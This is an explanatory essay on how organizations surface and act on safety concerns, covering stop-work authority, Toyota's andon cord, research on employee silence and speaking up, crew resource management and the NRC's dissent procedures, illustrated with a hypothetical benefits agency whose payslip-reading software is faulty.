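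Perrow's theory suggests a deeper limit, because he held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. People in such a system understand too little to see what is going wrong and have too little time to stop it. Extra safeguards add parts and therefore complexity. Perrow also argued that complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the work, that tight coupling calls for central control, and that no organization can do both. The most direct answer to this argument is the carriers' practice of moving authority up and down the hierarchy as the pace of work changes.

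The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two theories on the safety of US nuclear weapons, where one might expect reliability to be highest. He found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. His cases include the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the crash of a bomber near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. If nuclear weapons came that close to disaster without the public knowing, other organizations with clean records could have had close calls too, particularly ships that kept no record of the errors they caught.

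Defenders of the reliability research can reply that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They also never claimed that organizations could be free of error. Weick and Sutcliffe consider an organization reliable when its errors don't disable it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Sagan's close calls fit either theory. A reader can take them as proof that people were lucky or that their defenses worked.

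Leveson and colleagues also argue that both sides misclassified the systems in dispute. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. The Berkeley group studied carriers in peacetime, when they had many ways to delay or divert an aircraft. If this is right, the group's cases do not refute Perrow, because he was worried about a different kind of system.

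The argument also helps explain why the sailor's authority works. He can stop a landing safely because the aircraft can keep flying. An organization that wants its staff to halt an automated system therefore has to make sure the system can stop safely. The benefits agency could do this by continuing to pay people while it checks the program, but in a hospital that had dismissed the staff who once did the software's job, a halt might be as dangerous as the fault.

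### Which conditions hold in an office?

Weick and Sutcliffe think high-reliability organizations differ less from others than they seem to, because trouble in any organization starts with small signs that are easy to miss. But the aircraft carriers, control rooms and power plants had several advantages that an office may lack when its software affects people far away.

The most obvious difference is visible danger. Sailors on a flight deck work beside the aircraft, so they would see a crash immediately and might die in it. The payslip reviewer is in no danger, and nobody at the agency sees the cleaner lose her support, which happens miles away and perhaps weeks after the program misread her wages. Managers could make the harm more visible by sending reviewers the outcomes of appeals in cases they handled, but this would still be a much weaker signal than a crash.

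Constant training would be easier for the agency to copy. An aircraft carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months, and nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning. The agency could add payslips with known errors to its reviewers' work, then track who catches them and what happens to their reports. It would have to protect time for this, which even the Navy did not always manage.

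The carriers' technology was also fairly stable. The Navy had changed it enormously since the 1940s, but it was wary of novelty for its own sake, and in the 1980s radar operators still logged data with grease pencils. A sailor could learn what normal operation sounded like and expect it to sound the same the next month. If a supplier can replace the model inside the agency's software overnight, what the reviewers know about its faults may no longer apply. The agency could refuse each update until its staff had run it on a sample of old files and studied where the results differed.

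Shared goals are the hardest condition to reproduce. Officers on a carrier competed for promotion, but each gained when the unit did well and suffered when it did badly. In the agency, the director has a budget to meet, the supplier has a contract to keep, and the claimants don't belong to the organization. A partial remedy would be to charge the cost of every wrongly stopped benefit to the director's budget, so that pausing a faulty program would also save the director money.

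## Do workers use the authority to stop work when they have it?

Many industrial employers now give all their workers the authority to stop work, much like sailors on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. The evidence suggests that workers often don't use it when stopping means formally halting work because of danger. They stop much more readily when the stop is small, brings help quickly, or passes the job to someone better equipped to do it.

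### How a stop-work program should run

A stop-work program lets workers halt other people's jobs as well as their own. This goes further than US law, which protects workers who refuse their own dangerous tasks but gives them less protection when they stop someone else's.

The safety managers and trainers interviewed in *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, broadly agree on the procedure. A worker halts the job, a supervisor looks for the cause of the hazard, and work resumes once someone has dealt with it. The employer tells the worker what the investigation found, thanks them whatever the outcome, and doesn't simply bring in somebody more willing to finish the job.

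The article also reports a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment. Others knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up to compensate.

The poll measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they do. Its result also matters less if many people see the same hazard. If five workers each had a 60% chance of staying silent, independently of the others, the chance that all five would stay silent would be only about 8%. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent, because people who see a hazard together often assume that somebody else will deal with it.

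### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton did the cementing. All three had stop-work policies in place on the rig that day. Transocean's required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident.

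BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, hosts the 2011 report of the government panel that investigated the blowout. All the witnesses who testified knew about the authority to stop work. Nobody used it on the day of the blowout, although the crew encountered many anomalies that might have justified stopping.

One warning came from a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a sealed well to see whether oil or gas flows in. The panel concluded that BP and Transocean staff misinterpreted the results. Donald Vidrine, a BP supervisor on the rig, noted anomalies in the test, but BP engineer Mark Hafle failed to investigate or resolve them.

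The panel named the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the blowout, but it found no evidence that crew members were aware of the multiple anomalies. These findings are hard to reconcile, though perhaps several people each saw one or two anomalies and nobody connected them. BP had also failed to tell its contractors about every risk it knew of.

An earlier audit of the rig supports this explanation. The auditors praised the crew's leadership and the trust between teams, and most of the crew felt they understood the hazards of their own jobs. Their supervisors were less sure, and the auditors recorded the worry that "they don't know what they don't know." If that worry was justified, more courage would not have helped much, because workers can't use their authority to stop a job if they can't tell that something is wrong.

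Bonuses may have mattered too. Transocean based 60% of a rig worker's bonus on cost-related items and 20% on safety. The panel thought the scheme created conflicting priorities, though it found no evidence that bonuses directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance or downtime.

### Who takes the blame, and who restarts the work?

After the Macondo disaster, US regulators made stop-work programs compulsory offshore. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) argued that the new rule called for much the same programs as BP and Transocean already had.

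One objection to the stop-work rule is that it gives workers the responsibility to stop dangerous work as well as the authority. Workers may be criticized for the delay if they halt a job and blamed for an accident if they don't, so some might avoid looking closely for hazards. British and Norwegian law impose no such duty on offshore workers' elected safety representatives, and a Norwegian representative who halts work is not liable for the resulting losses.

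A similar duty to stop work seemed to help on the aircraft carriers, but sailors there could see the hazards and were not punished for mistaken calls. If either condition is missing, the duty mainly lets the employer blame workers.

Promises of protection may not convince people whose jobs are insecure. After a 2012 explosion on a production platform owned by the company Black Elk, government investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept contractors from stopping the work. This was a serious weakness because contract workers made up most of the front-line workforce offshore.

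The rule also applies only to imminent danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that the loss of a critical safety barrier should be enough to stop work, even if the other barriers still hold. The limit would be a bigger problem in an office that copied the rule, because harm from misread payslips builds up over months and might never count as imminent.

Finally, the investigators criticized the rule for letting management appoint the person who decides when work may resume. That person may be far from the site and under pressure to limit the cost of the delay. In Norway, when a safety representative halts work, it stays halted until the labor inspectorate decides whether it can continue. In Australia, representatives who still see an imminent danger after a supervisor has acted can ask the regulator to inspect, and work resumes only once the regulator finds it safe. The investigators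 expected disputes to reach a regulator only occasionally, but thought the possibility gave managers a strong reason to settle them. A benefits agency could give an outside auditor this role, so that the director who pays for a pause doesn't decide alone when it ends.

### What workers report and what they do

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues ran ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry to find out what helps or hinders people in stopping an unsafe task (*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, 2018). They concluded that stopping depended on procedures, social setting and technical conditions as well as a worker's willingness. According to a summary of the results in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the obstacles included fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and insecure employment.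 Support from managers and teammates helped, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason for stopping.

A formal stop can also create work and trouble for the person who calls it. For his master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six employees from safety-critical industries in Western Canada. He found that bureaucracy and the possibility of a reprimand made formal schemes counterproductive, and that workers instead stopped unsafe work by casually warning a colleague in danger.

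Six interviews can't establish how common this is. An informal warning fixes only one case, as each of the payslip reviewer's forty corrections did, and the next crew may run into the same hazard unless somebody also reports it.

Both studies relied on what workers told researchers. David Provan, who worked on the focus groups, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that he and his colleagues had never observed anyone deciding to stop. His guest, Jop Havinga, had observed such decisions during three months at a water utility, where he rode along with six crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired burst mains and leaking pipes.

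Havinga and his co-authors counted a stop whenever a crew chose not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered that choice. By this definition, crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part. They usually returned the job to the schedulers with a note about what it needed.

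The crews stopped for practical reasons. Another crew might have better equipment or more people, or the repair might run past the end of the shift or cut off customers' water at dinner time. The operators saw these as decisions about how best to do the job, not about safety, although a larger or less tired crew would often be safer too.

Formal procedures rarely led crews to stop work. Crews had to complete checklists before certain hazardous activities, and the utility expected them to cancel a job if they couldn't meet a requirement and had no special permission. All but one crew said that at least one of that day's checklists included a requirement they couldn't meet. They did the work anyway, because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same problem.

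Havinga saw only one job stopped by a checklist requirement. The crew was doing a repair inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. The operator knew the rule and phoned the schedulers without opening the checklist. Unlike the impossible items, this requirement gave him a good reason to stop, because the schedulers could book an observer, which would make the next crew safer.

It also helped that schedulers accepted operators' assessment of a job without having to be persuaded, and that operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. Operators were more reluctant to stop when they had already dug a hole in the street, when residents had no water, or when no other crew was free to take over an urgent job.

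Havinga and colleagues conclude that employers should give workers better alternatives to carrying on, and rely less on assertiveness training and formal policies. This seems sensible, but the evidence comes from one utility and uses a very broad definition of stopping. An operator who hands over a noisy repair at night might still hesitate to halt a dangerous job that his boss wants finished. Havinga accepted on the podcast that some decisions to stop are difficult, and said he expected better organization of the work could prevent many of them. The study did not test this, or whether the frequent handovers reduced accidents.

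### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota designed its assembly lines to make asking for help easy. A rope called an andon cord runs within reach of the workers, though some plants use a button instead. When a worker notices a problem and pulls the cord, a lamp shows which workstation needs help, and a team leader comes over.

The line keeps moving at first and stops only if the problem remains unsolved when the line reaches a fixed position, roughly the end of the worker's current job. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the delay gives the leader time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop. Even then, only one segment stops, because stocks of partly built cars between segments keep the others running (Lean Blog, 2024).

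If each job takes 55 seconds and a worker pulls the cord after 15, the leader has about 40 seconds to fix the problem before anything stops. Most pulls therefore cost very little, so it makes sense to pull the cord even when a problem is unlikely. Suppose a pull uses $2 of a leader's time and a loose bolt would cost $400 to fix once the car is finished. The worker should pull the cord if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the bolt is loose. If every pull stopped the line at a cost of $2,000, pulling the cord for that bolt would never be worthwhile, even if the worker were certain it was loose. Lean Blog (2014) reports from visits to Toyota's plants that the company encourages workers to pull the cord when they merely suspect a problem, and that a leader arrives within seconds to help.

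Toyota's workers pull the cord often, though published figures differ widely. Lean Blog (2007) cites 2,000 pulls a week at the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy, a firm that teaches Toyota's methods, cites 5,000 a day from the plant's virtual tour, which would be 25,000 over a five-day week. The two figures may measure different things or come from different years.

Either figure is far higher than the one for a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Workers there pulled their cord about twice a week, according to a BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). Ford had the same kind of device, so the cord alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show which plant built better vehicles, and a low count could mean there was little to report. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production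 system, held that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

Some safety managers see frequent stops as a sign of a larger problem. Eric Bertolet, one of those interviewed by Safety+Health, argues that employers shouldn't give people unsafe work in the first place. He is right about emergency halts. If workers stopped a crane every day because its load might fall, the employer should fix the crane. But most andon pulls are requests for help with a part that doesn't fit or a bolt that may be loose, and managers should want to hear about many of those.

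Toyota also needs enough staff to respond quickly. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes the team leader's job as being available when workers need support, rather than making parts every second. When nobody is calling, the leader investigates earlier calls and tries to prevent the same problems from recurring. Without this follow-up, the cord would produce thousands of overrides but few changes to the system.

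### A small stop for an office system

The benefits agency could give its reviewers something similar. A reviewer who doubted a wage figure would press a button that held the decision on that one file, and the claimant would keep receiving money in the meantime. The hold would go to a colleague who understood the program, had no files of their own to finish, and had to respond within an hour.

If reviewers handled 2,000 files a week and held one in twenty, that colleague would get 100 holds. Handling them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, leaving roughly half the week to look for patterns. Three holds in a morning over running totals would be a good reason to check the archive and, if the fault was real, to stop the program from reading that payslip layout. The colleague would need the authority to order this. Otherwise, the reviewers would get a quick, sympathetic reply, but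 the program would still have the same fault.

The agency would also need a few clerks who could still assess the claims in held files by hand. If a held file returned to the same program the next day, reviewers would soon stop pressing the button. The water crews readily stopped work because another crew could often do the job better, but they ignored checklist items that no crew could satisfy.

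Halting the whole program would still be a harder decision, with thousands of claimants waiting. Reviewers who held files every week, and saw managers take those holds seriously, might be more willing to call for a halt, though none of these studies tested that. The agency would also have to watch for reviewers who never held a file. Ohno's remark applies here, because a week without holds could mean that the program was working perfectly or that the reviewers had given up. The agency could find out which by adding test payslips with known errors and checking whether reviewers held them.

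## Why do people keep concerns to themselves, and what helps them speak?

A benefits reviewer who notices the misread payslips may say nothing because she expects to suffer for speaking (fear) or because she expects nothing to change (futility). The director sees the same silence in both cases, but fear and futility need different remedies. Protection from retaliation may reassure a frightened reviewer, but it does nothing for one who thinks nobody will read her memo.

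A small calculation shows how the two combine. Let c be what the reviewer expects speaking to cost her, B what a repair would be worth to her, and q the chance, as she sees it, that speaking will bring one about. Speaking is worthwhile for her if q × B is greater than c, or:

q > c/B

Suppose an employee values fixing the program at $1,000 and expects to lose $200 worth of goodwill by complaining. She will speak up if she thinks the chance of success is above 20%. If she thinks it is only 2%, the agency could get her to speak up either by reducing the loss to less than $20 or by convincing her that one complaint in four gets results.

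People don't decide this coolly, of course. Some speak out of duty whatever the odds, and frightened people tend to overestimate the danger.

### What employees say about their silence

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at one university, most of whom worked outside finance. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important.

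When asked why they kept concerns to themselves, 30% of respondents mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to their working relationships, 25% the futility of speaking up, and 22.5% retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Many gave more than one reason. Fear was therefore more common than futility, but much of it was fear of harm that no law or company rule against retaliation can prevent, such as colleagues no longer enjoying working with the person who complained. Milliken and colleagues suggest that the label can do lasting harm, because colleagues cooperate less with someone they distrust, and that person's work then suffers.

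People also kept quiet because speaking up seemed futile. A man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues shared his frustration with a faulty piece of a system, but nobody in Texas was responding. Of the 34, 26 believed that coworkers knew about the same issue they did and also felt uncomfortable raising it. A director can easily hear nothing about a fault that many reviewers discuss among themselves.

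Forty volunteers from business school classes can't show how common silence is, and the question covered their whole time with an employer. A larger survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, covered recent experience. Of the 771 trainees who had worked in clinical settings, 88.3% had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. But 68.9% had stopped a colleague from making an error, which means many of the same people must speak up on some occasions and stay silent on others.

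### Unspoken rules about speaking to superiors

Employees keep good ideas to themselves too, and fear of punishment is a poor explanation for that. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, who study organizations, interviewed more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company. Edmondson recalls in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that people held back suggestions for improving the work as well as bad news.

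Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, traced this to beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified five, which Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice* illustrates with sample statements:

- Whoever helped create a process will take offense if others suggest changing it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
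- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of the group without a warning beforehand.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Detert and Edmondson then built survey measures of these beliefs and found that they helped predict silence even after accounting for other explanations. A person who holds these beliefs may stay silent because she feels it isn't her place to speak, and she may not feel afraid.

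The payslip reviewer could run into all five. The director may have chosen the program, her team leader may look careless if the memo goes higher, and she has no access to the code that would prove her right. NASA's managers demanded proof from the engineers who were worried about the shuttle. The reviewer may hold back even if nobody at the agency asks her for proof, because she believes she needs it. Her managers could openly contradict that belief by asking staff to report suspicions before they have evidence.

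IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked silence to a feeling of powerlessness, and that the effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. But employees also pay attention to more senior leaders. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* describes 89 interviews at a large technology firm, in which employees explaining their beliefs about speaking up mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. A friendly team leader may therefore not be enough to get employees to speak up if the director has a reputation for shouting.

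### Psychological safety

In 1999, Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Team members rate how much they agree that, for example, it is safe to take a risk on the team, and researchers combine the ratings into a group score.

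In the survey of trainees, those who rated their workplace as more encouraging were more likely to speak up. But the survey measured both at once, so the trainees may have rated their workplace highly because they had already spoken up and come to no harm.

Psychological safety also addresses the fear of speaking up better than the belief that speaking up is futile. The agency's reviewers could feel comfortable criticizing the payslip program in front of their team leader, and so score high on psychological safety, while knowing that neither they nor the team leader could change the software.

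### Simulated emergencies

Because questionnaires record only what people say they do, medical researchers observe behavior directly by staging emergencies with a mannequin or a simulator. Someone plays a senior doctor who makes a dangerous mistake, and the researchers record whether the junior objects.

People can feel a hierarchy even when they know it is simulated. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of trainee doctors in a simulated obstetric case, the participants knew that the "supervising physician" was a more senior trainee. They still felt the hierarchy, and one said he or she had not challenged the decision because the other person was staff.

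A senior colleague's manner can affect whether people speak up. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them during a simulated operation. Noort, Reader and Gillespie cite this trial in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021) among the evidence that encouragement from leaders makes people more likely to speak up.

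Other researchers have tried to change what junior staff do instead. A common tool is the two-challenge rule, which anesthesiology courses adapted from aviation, according to KevinMD (2013). Under this rule, someone who raises a concern and gets no adequate answer raises it again. If that fails too, she takes stronger action, such as taking over the task or calling in someone with more authority. The rule makes persistence look like ordinary procedure, which should help people who worry about seeming rude, and it gives them a next step when the senior person won't listen.

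In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to trainee anesthesiologists, who then spoke up better in simulations. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, note that the researchers had still expected much higher scores, because they had told the trainees they would get chances to practice speaking up.

Experienced doctors may be harder to change. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2016) reports a randomized trial with 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Before a simulated operation, 35 of them took a 50-minute workshop that covered the reasons for speaking up, conversational techniques and role-play. The other 36 took it afterwards. According to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability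 to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, during the simulation the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein.

The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three events. Only a quarter of the participants spoke up to the fellow anesthesiologist. Afterwards, participants listed uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected among the main obstacles.

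The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If 25% of untrained doctors would speak up, training would have to raise that to about 57% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Still, the result should worry any organization that plans to get its staff to speak up with an hour of training.

Counting objections also has a drawback. In another simulation study, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, junior staff challenged a leader's poor decisions weakly or not at all, and the reason they cited most was that the patient was awake. A hint may sometimes be the considerate way to object, though it is also easier to miss.

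### Does training reduce harm?

O’Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare and found mixed results. Later evidence on nurses is more encouraging. AHRQ PSNet's *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023) summarizes a review by Chen and colleagues of 11 studies, in which training significantly improved nurses' behavior. They estimated a pooled improvement of 0.58 standard deviations, which means the average trained nurse would do better than about 72% of untrained ones. The uncertainty is large, and the figure would be 56% at the low end of the 95% confidence interval.

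Nearly all of this research measures speech, attitudes or behavior in a simulator. An earlier review of assertiveness training, summarized by AHRQ PSNet, also found that the training worked for nurses and medical trainees, but none of its studies examined the direct effect on clinical outcomes. One of O'Donovan and McAuliffe's 14 interventions was followed by a marked fall in near misses and serious events that required an investigation. That is promising, but hospitals also record fewer near misses when staff stop reporting them.

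Speaking up seems to go with better work. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) reports an observational study of 31 anesthesia teams, in which teams that used speaking-up techniques performed better technically in a simulator. Speaking up may have improved their work, or skilled teams may find it easier to speak up.

### What crew resource management changed in cockpits

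Aviation has tried longer than medicine to change both how junior staff raise concerns and how their superiors respond. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed in Portland, Oregon, after its captain failed to respond properly to his crew's warnings. In the early 1980s airlines began to introduce crew resource management, a form of teamwork training that, among other things, teaches junior crew to state their concerns clearly and captains to invite and weigh them.

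Noort and colleagues studied cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Their assistants recorded each time a crew member raised a hazard and whether others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it. Someone on the crew raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. On one flight, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew looked for a strobe light, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

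Silence alone therefore can't explain most of these accidents. But the measure is generous, because a single remark by anyone, including the captain, was enough to count. A co-pilot could have mentioned the weather and kept quiet about the captain's mistake.

After the introduction of crew resource management, crews listened better but raised hazards less often. Noort and colleagues suggest that people may not need to repeat themselves once somebody listens. They found these changes only among airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less ready to accept inequalities of rank. Across all the transcripts, crew members raised fewer hazards when others had responded poorly, which fits the idea that people stay silent when speaking up seems futile, even when their own lives are at stake.

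Noort and colleagues had no safe flights to compare with the crashes, which is the opposite of the problem with the research on aircraft carriers. If the training helped a crew avoid an accident, that flight isn't in the data. Airlines also adopted the training at different times, while aircraft were changing. The transcripts moderately support the claim that captains learned to listen, but they can't show how many accidents that prevented.

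Researchers have paid far less attention to silence among people who build or run AI systems. A sound survey would guarantee anonymity and ask people about their most recent safety concern. It would ask whom they told and what happened next or, if they told nobody, whether they feared the consequences or expected no result. It would also draw a random sample from staff lists, because an online poll of volunteers could easily attract mostly people with a grievance.

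### When the rest of the channel is blocked

In an operating room or a cockpit, the person who needs to hear a concern is usually within earshot and can act on it at once. The payslip reviewer's concern has to go through a team leader, a director and a supplier. The same training would therefore probably achieve less at the agency than simulator results suggest.

Across the nursing studies, the share of nurses who spoke up about errors rose from 38% before training to 78% after it. If the agency's training worked as well, and 100 reviewers each noticed a different fault, 78 would speak up instead of 38. But if only one reported fault in ten got fixed, the number of repairs would rise from about four to about eight, while the number of reviewers whose reports led to no repair would rise from 34 to 70. Those 70 would have good reason to think speaking up was futile, and they would probably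 tell their colleagues. Several of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to keep quiet from what happened to others.

If the agency skipped the training and fixed four in ten reported faults, it would make about 15 repairs and disappoint only 23 people. More reviewers might then speak up without training, because they would have seen reports lead to repairs.

The agency could still benefit from training the people who receive concerns. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, a study of simulated patient discharges, recommends training receivers and speakers equally, and teaching receivers to understand a concern before they reply to it or try to fix it. A team leader with that training would ask to see the payslips before explaining why the supplier can't change the program until spring.

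## Does a formal right to dissent or veto change decisions?

Even a team leader who has learned to listen may hear the payslip reviewer out, disagree with her and do nothing. A right to dissent would guarantee the reviewer an answer, and a right to veto would let her stop the decision.

Giving staff the right to have their objections answered takes time and may delay a decision for weeks, but the person in charge can still overrule a mistaken objection. A mistaken veto blocks a good decision, and each additional veto holder makes that more likely. However, a manager who only has to answer objections can reply politely to a correct one and carry on regardless. It therefore makes sense to give many people the right to dissent and few people a veto, provided that objections sometimes change decisions.

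The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two long-running dissent procedures that auditors and its own staff have studied.

### Declining to sign

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they concur. Since 2006 an agency-wide non-concurrence process has let them decline and give their reasons. A directive, NRC (2020), set out the steps:

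1. The staff member discusses her disagreement informally, which should settle most cases.
2. If it doesn't, she fills in a form with her reasons and the alternative she proposes. She can ask for a written evaluation.
3. Her supervisor reads the form and may join her in declining to sign.
4. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her, consults the others involved and, if she asked for one, writes an evaluation that an outsider could follow.
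5. The form goes to everyone whose signature the document needs. Colleagues who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.
6. A senior manager, usually above the person who will sign the finished document, reviews the objection. The signer then issues the document, with or without changes.

Her refusal delays the document but can't block it. In rare cases the signer may go ahead before the evaluation is finished, after coordinating with the office that runs the process. If she loses, she still has to do her assigned work on the document. The fifth step may be the most useful, because it shows her reasons to colleagues who would otherwise see only a missing signature.

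The right belongs to people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, though managers can extend it to others. Under such a rule the payslip reviewer would probably not have it, since nobody asked her to sign off the supplier's software. A benefits agency that copied the procedure would have to put some front-line reviewers on the approval list for each new release.

### Asking for a panel

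The NRC's other procedure, the differing professional opinion, applies to positions the agency has already adopted, so it would suit a program already in use. Almost any employee or contractor can file one.

Under the rules in NRC (2023), a person filing an objection describes the agency's position, why she thinks it is wrong and what will follow if nothing changes. If the objection passes screening, a panel, usually of three people, reviews it. One member normally comes from a list she supplies, and the chair can't be her boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The members agree with her on a summary of the issues, gather evidence and write a report. They should ignore her qualifications and motives.

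A senior official, such as the director of the responsible office, then decides and explains the decision. The panel's advice doesn't bind that official. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's head of operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The NRC aimed to finish within 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total.

A panel can strongly criticize a decision even when it can only advise. One such panel examined the NRC's decision to let the Palo Verde nuclear plant keep running with an emergency diesel generator out of service. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel found no discernible difference between this request and one from another plant that the NRC had refused.

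### What became of the objections

Staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, according to NRC (2014). Officials decided 24 of them, and one was withdrawn. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) reports that auditors searched the agency's records and found 20 non-concurrence forms from a three-year period. The auditors thought there might be more because the office in charge had not kept track.

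These counts don't show how many objections changed a decision, though some clearly did. Two differing professional opinions that the NRC had closed by the end of 2005 led to improved procedures. One concerned mock attacks on nuclear plants. Evaluators had focused on whether the guards defended their targets, and the NRC planned to change the system by adding assessment tools to identify weaknesses as well.

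In a paper proposing new criteria for which reactor inspection findings count as more than minor, NRC staff told the commissioners that a colleague had declined to concur. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the criteria in March 2026. The approval alone doesn't show whether the objection had changed the proposal before it reached them.

The NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey missed filers who had left the agency, some perhaps because of how it treated them.

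Formal procedures can be useful even if few formal objections succeed. Suppose staff raise 100 good objections and managers accept 90 of them in conversation. If staff pursue the other ten formally and two succeed, the formal procedure has a success rate of 20%, but the agency has acted on 92% of the objections. Managers may accept some objections early because they know that a formal one could follow. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, acknowledged that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle this way.

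### Do staff trust the procedures?

Trust in the NRC's procedures has been mixed. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study that compiles surveys from several decades. In 1994, 25% of respondents thought the climate favored filing a formal objection, and 40% thought it did not. In 2015, about 62% said they were willing to use one of the two procedures. About 15% said they were not, and 82% of that group feared negative consequences.

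Some people who had used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) dissent procedures reported career setbacks afterward. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. Utility Dive reported on a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, in which every respondent felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Very few people answered the 2016 survey, and the NRC redacted the figures to protect their anonymity.

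These surveys recorded perceptions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The Inspector General's auditors checked actual appraisals and found three people whose ratings fell immediately after they declined to concur, though nothing in the appraisals linked the two. The auditors interviewed 17 objectors but had no comparison group. If they checked appraisals for all 17, and one employee in six gets a lower rating in an ordinary year, chance would produce about three lower ratings. Even if chance explains the lower ratings, colleagues who hear about them may decide to keep quiet.

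### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a similar right since 1971, when the State Department created its Dissent Channel as its staff disagreed bitterly over the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send criticism of policy directly to the department's leadership. Under the department's rules, its policy planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules also forbid retaliation.

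Staff used the channel 123 times in its first four decades, and policy seldom visibly changed. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, forwarded a message from 20 American officials who condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. About a thousand officials signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, and his press secretary suggested that they accept the policy or leave.

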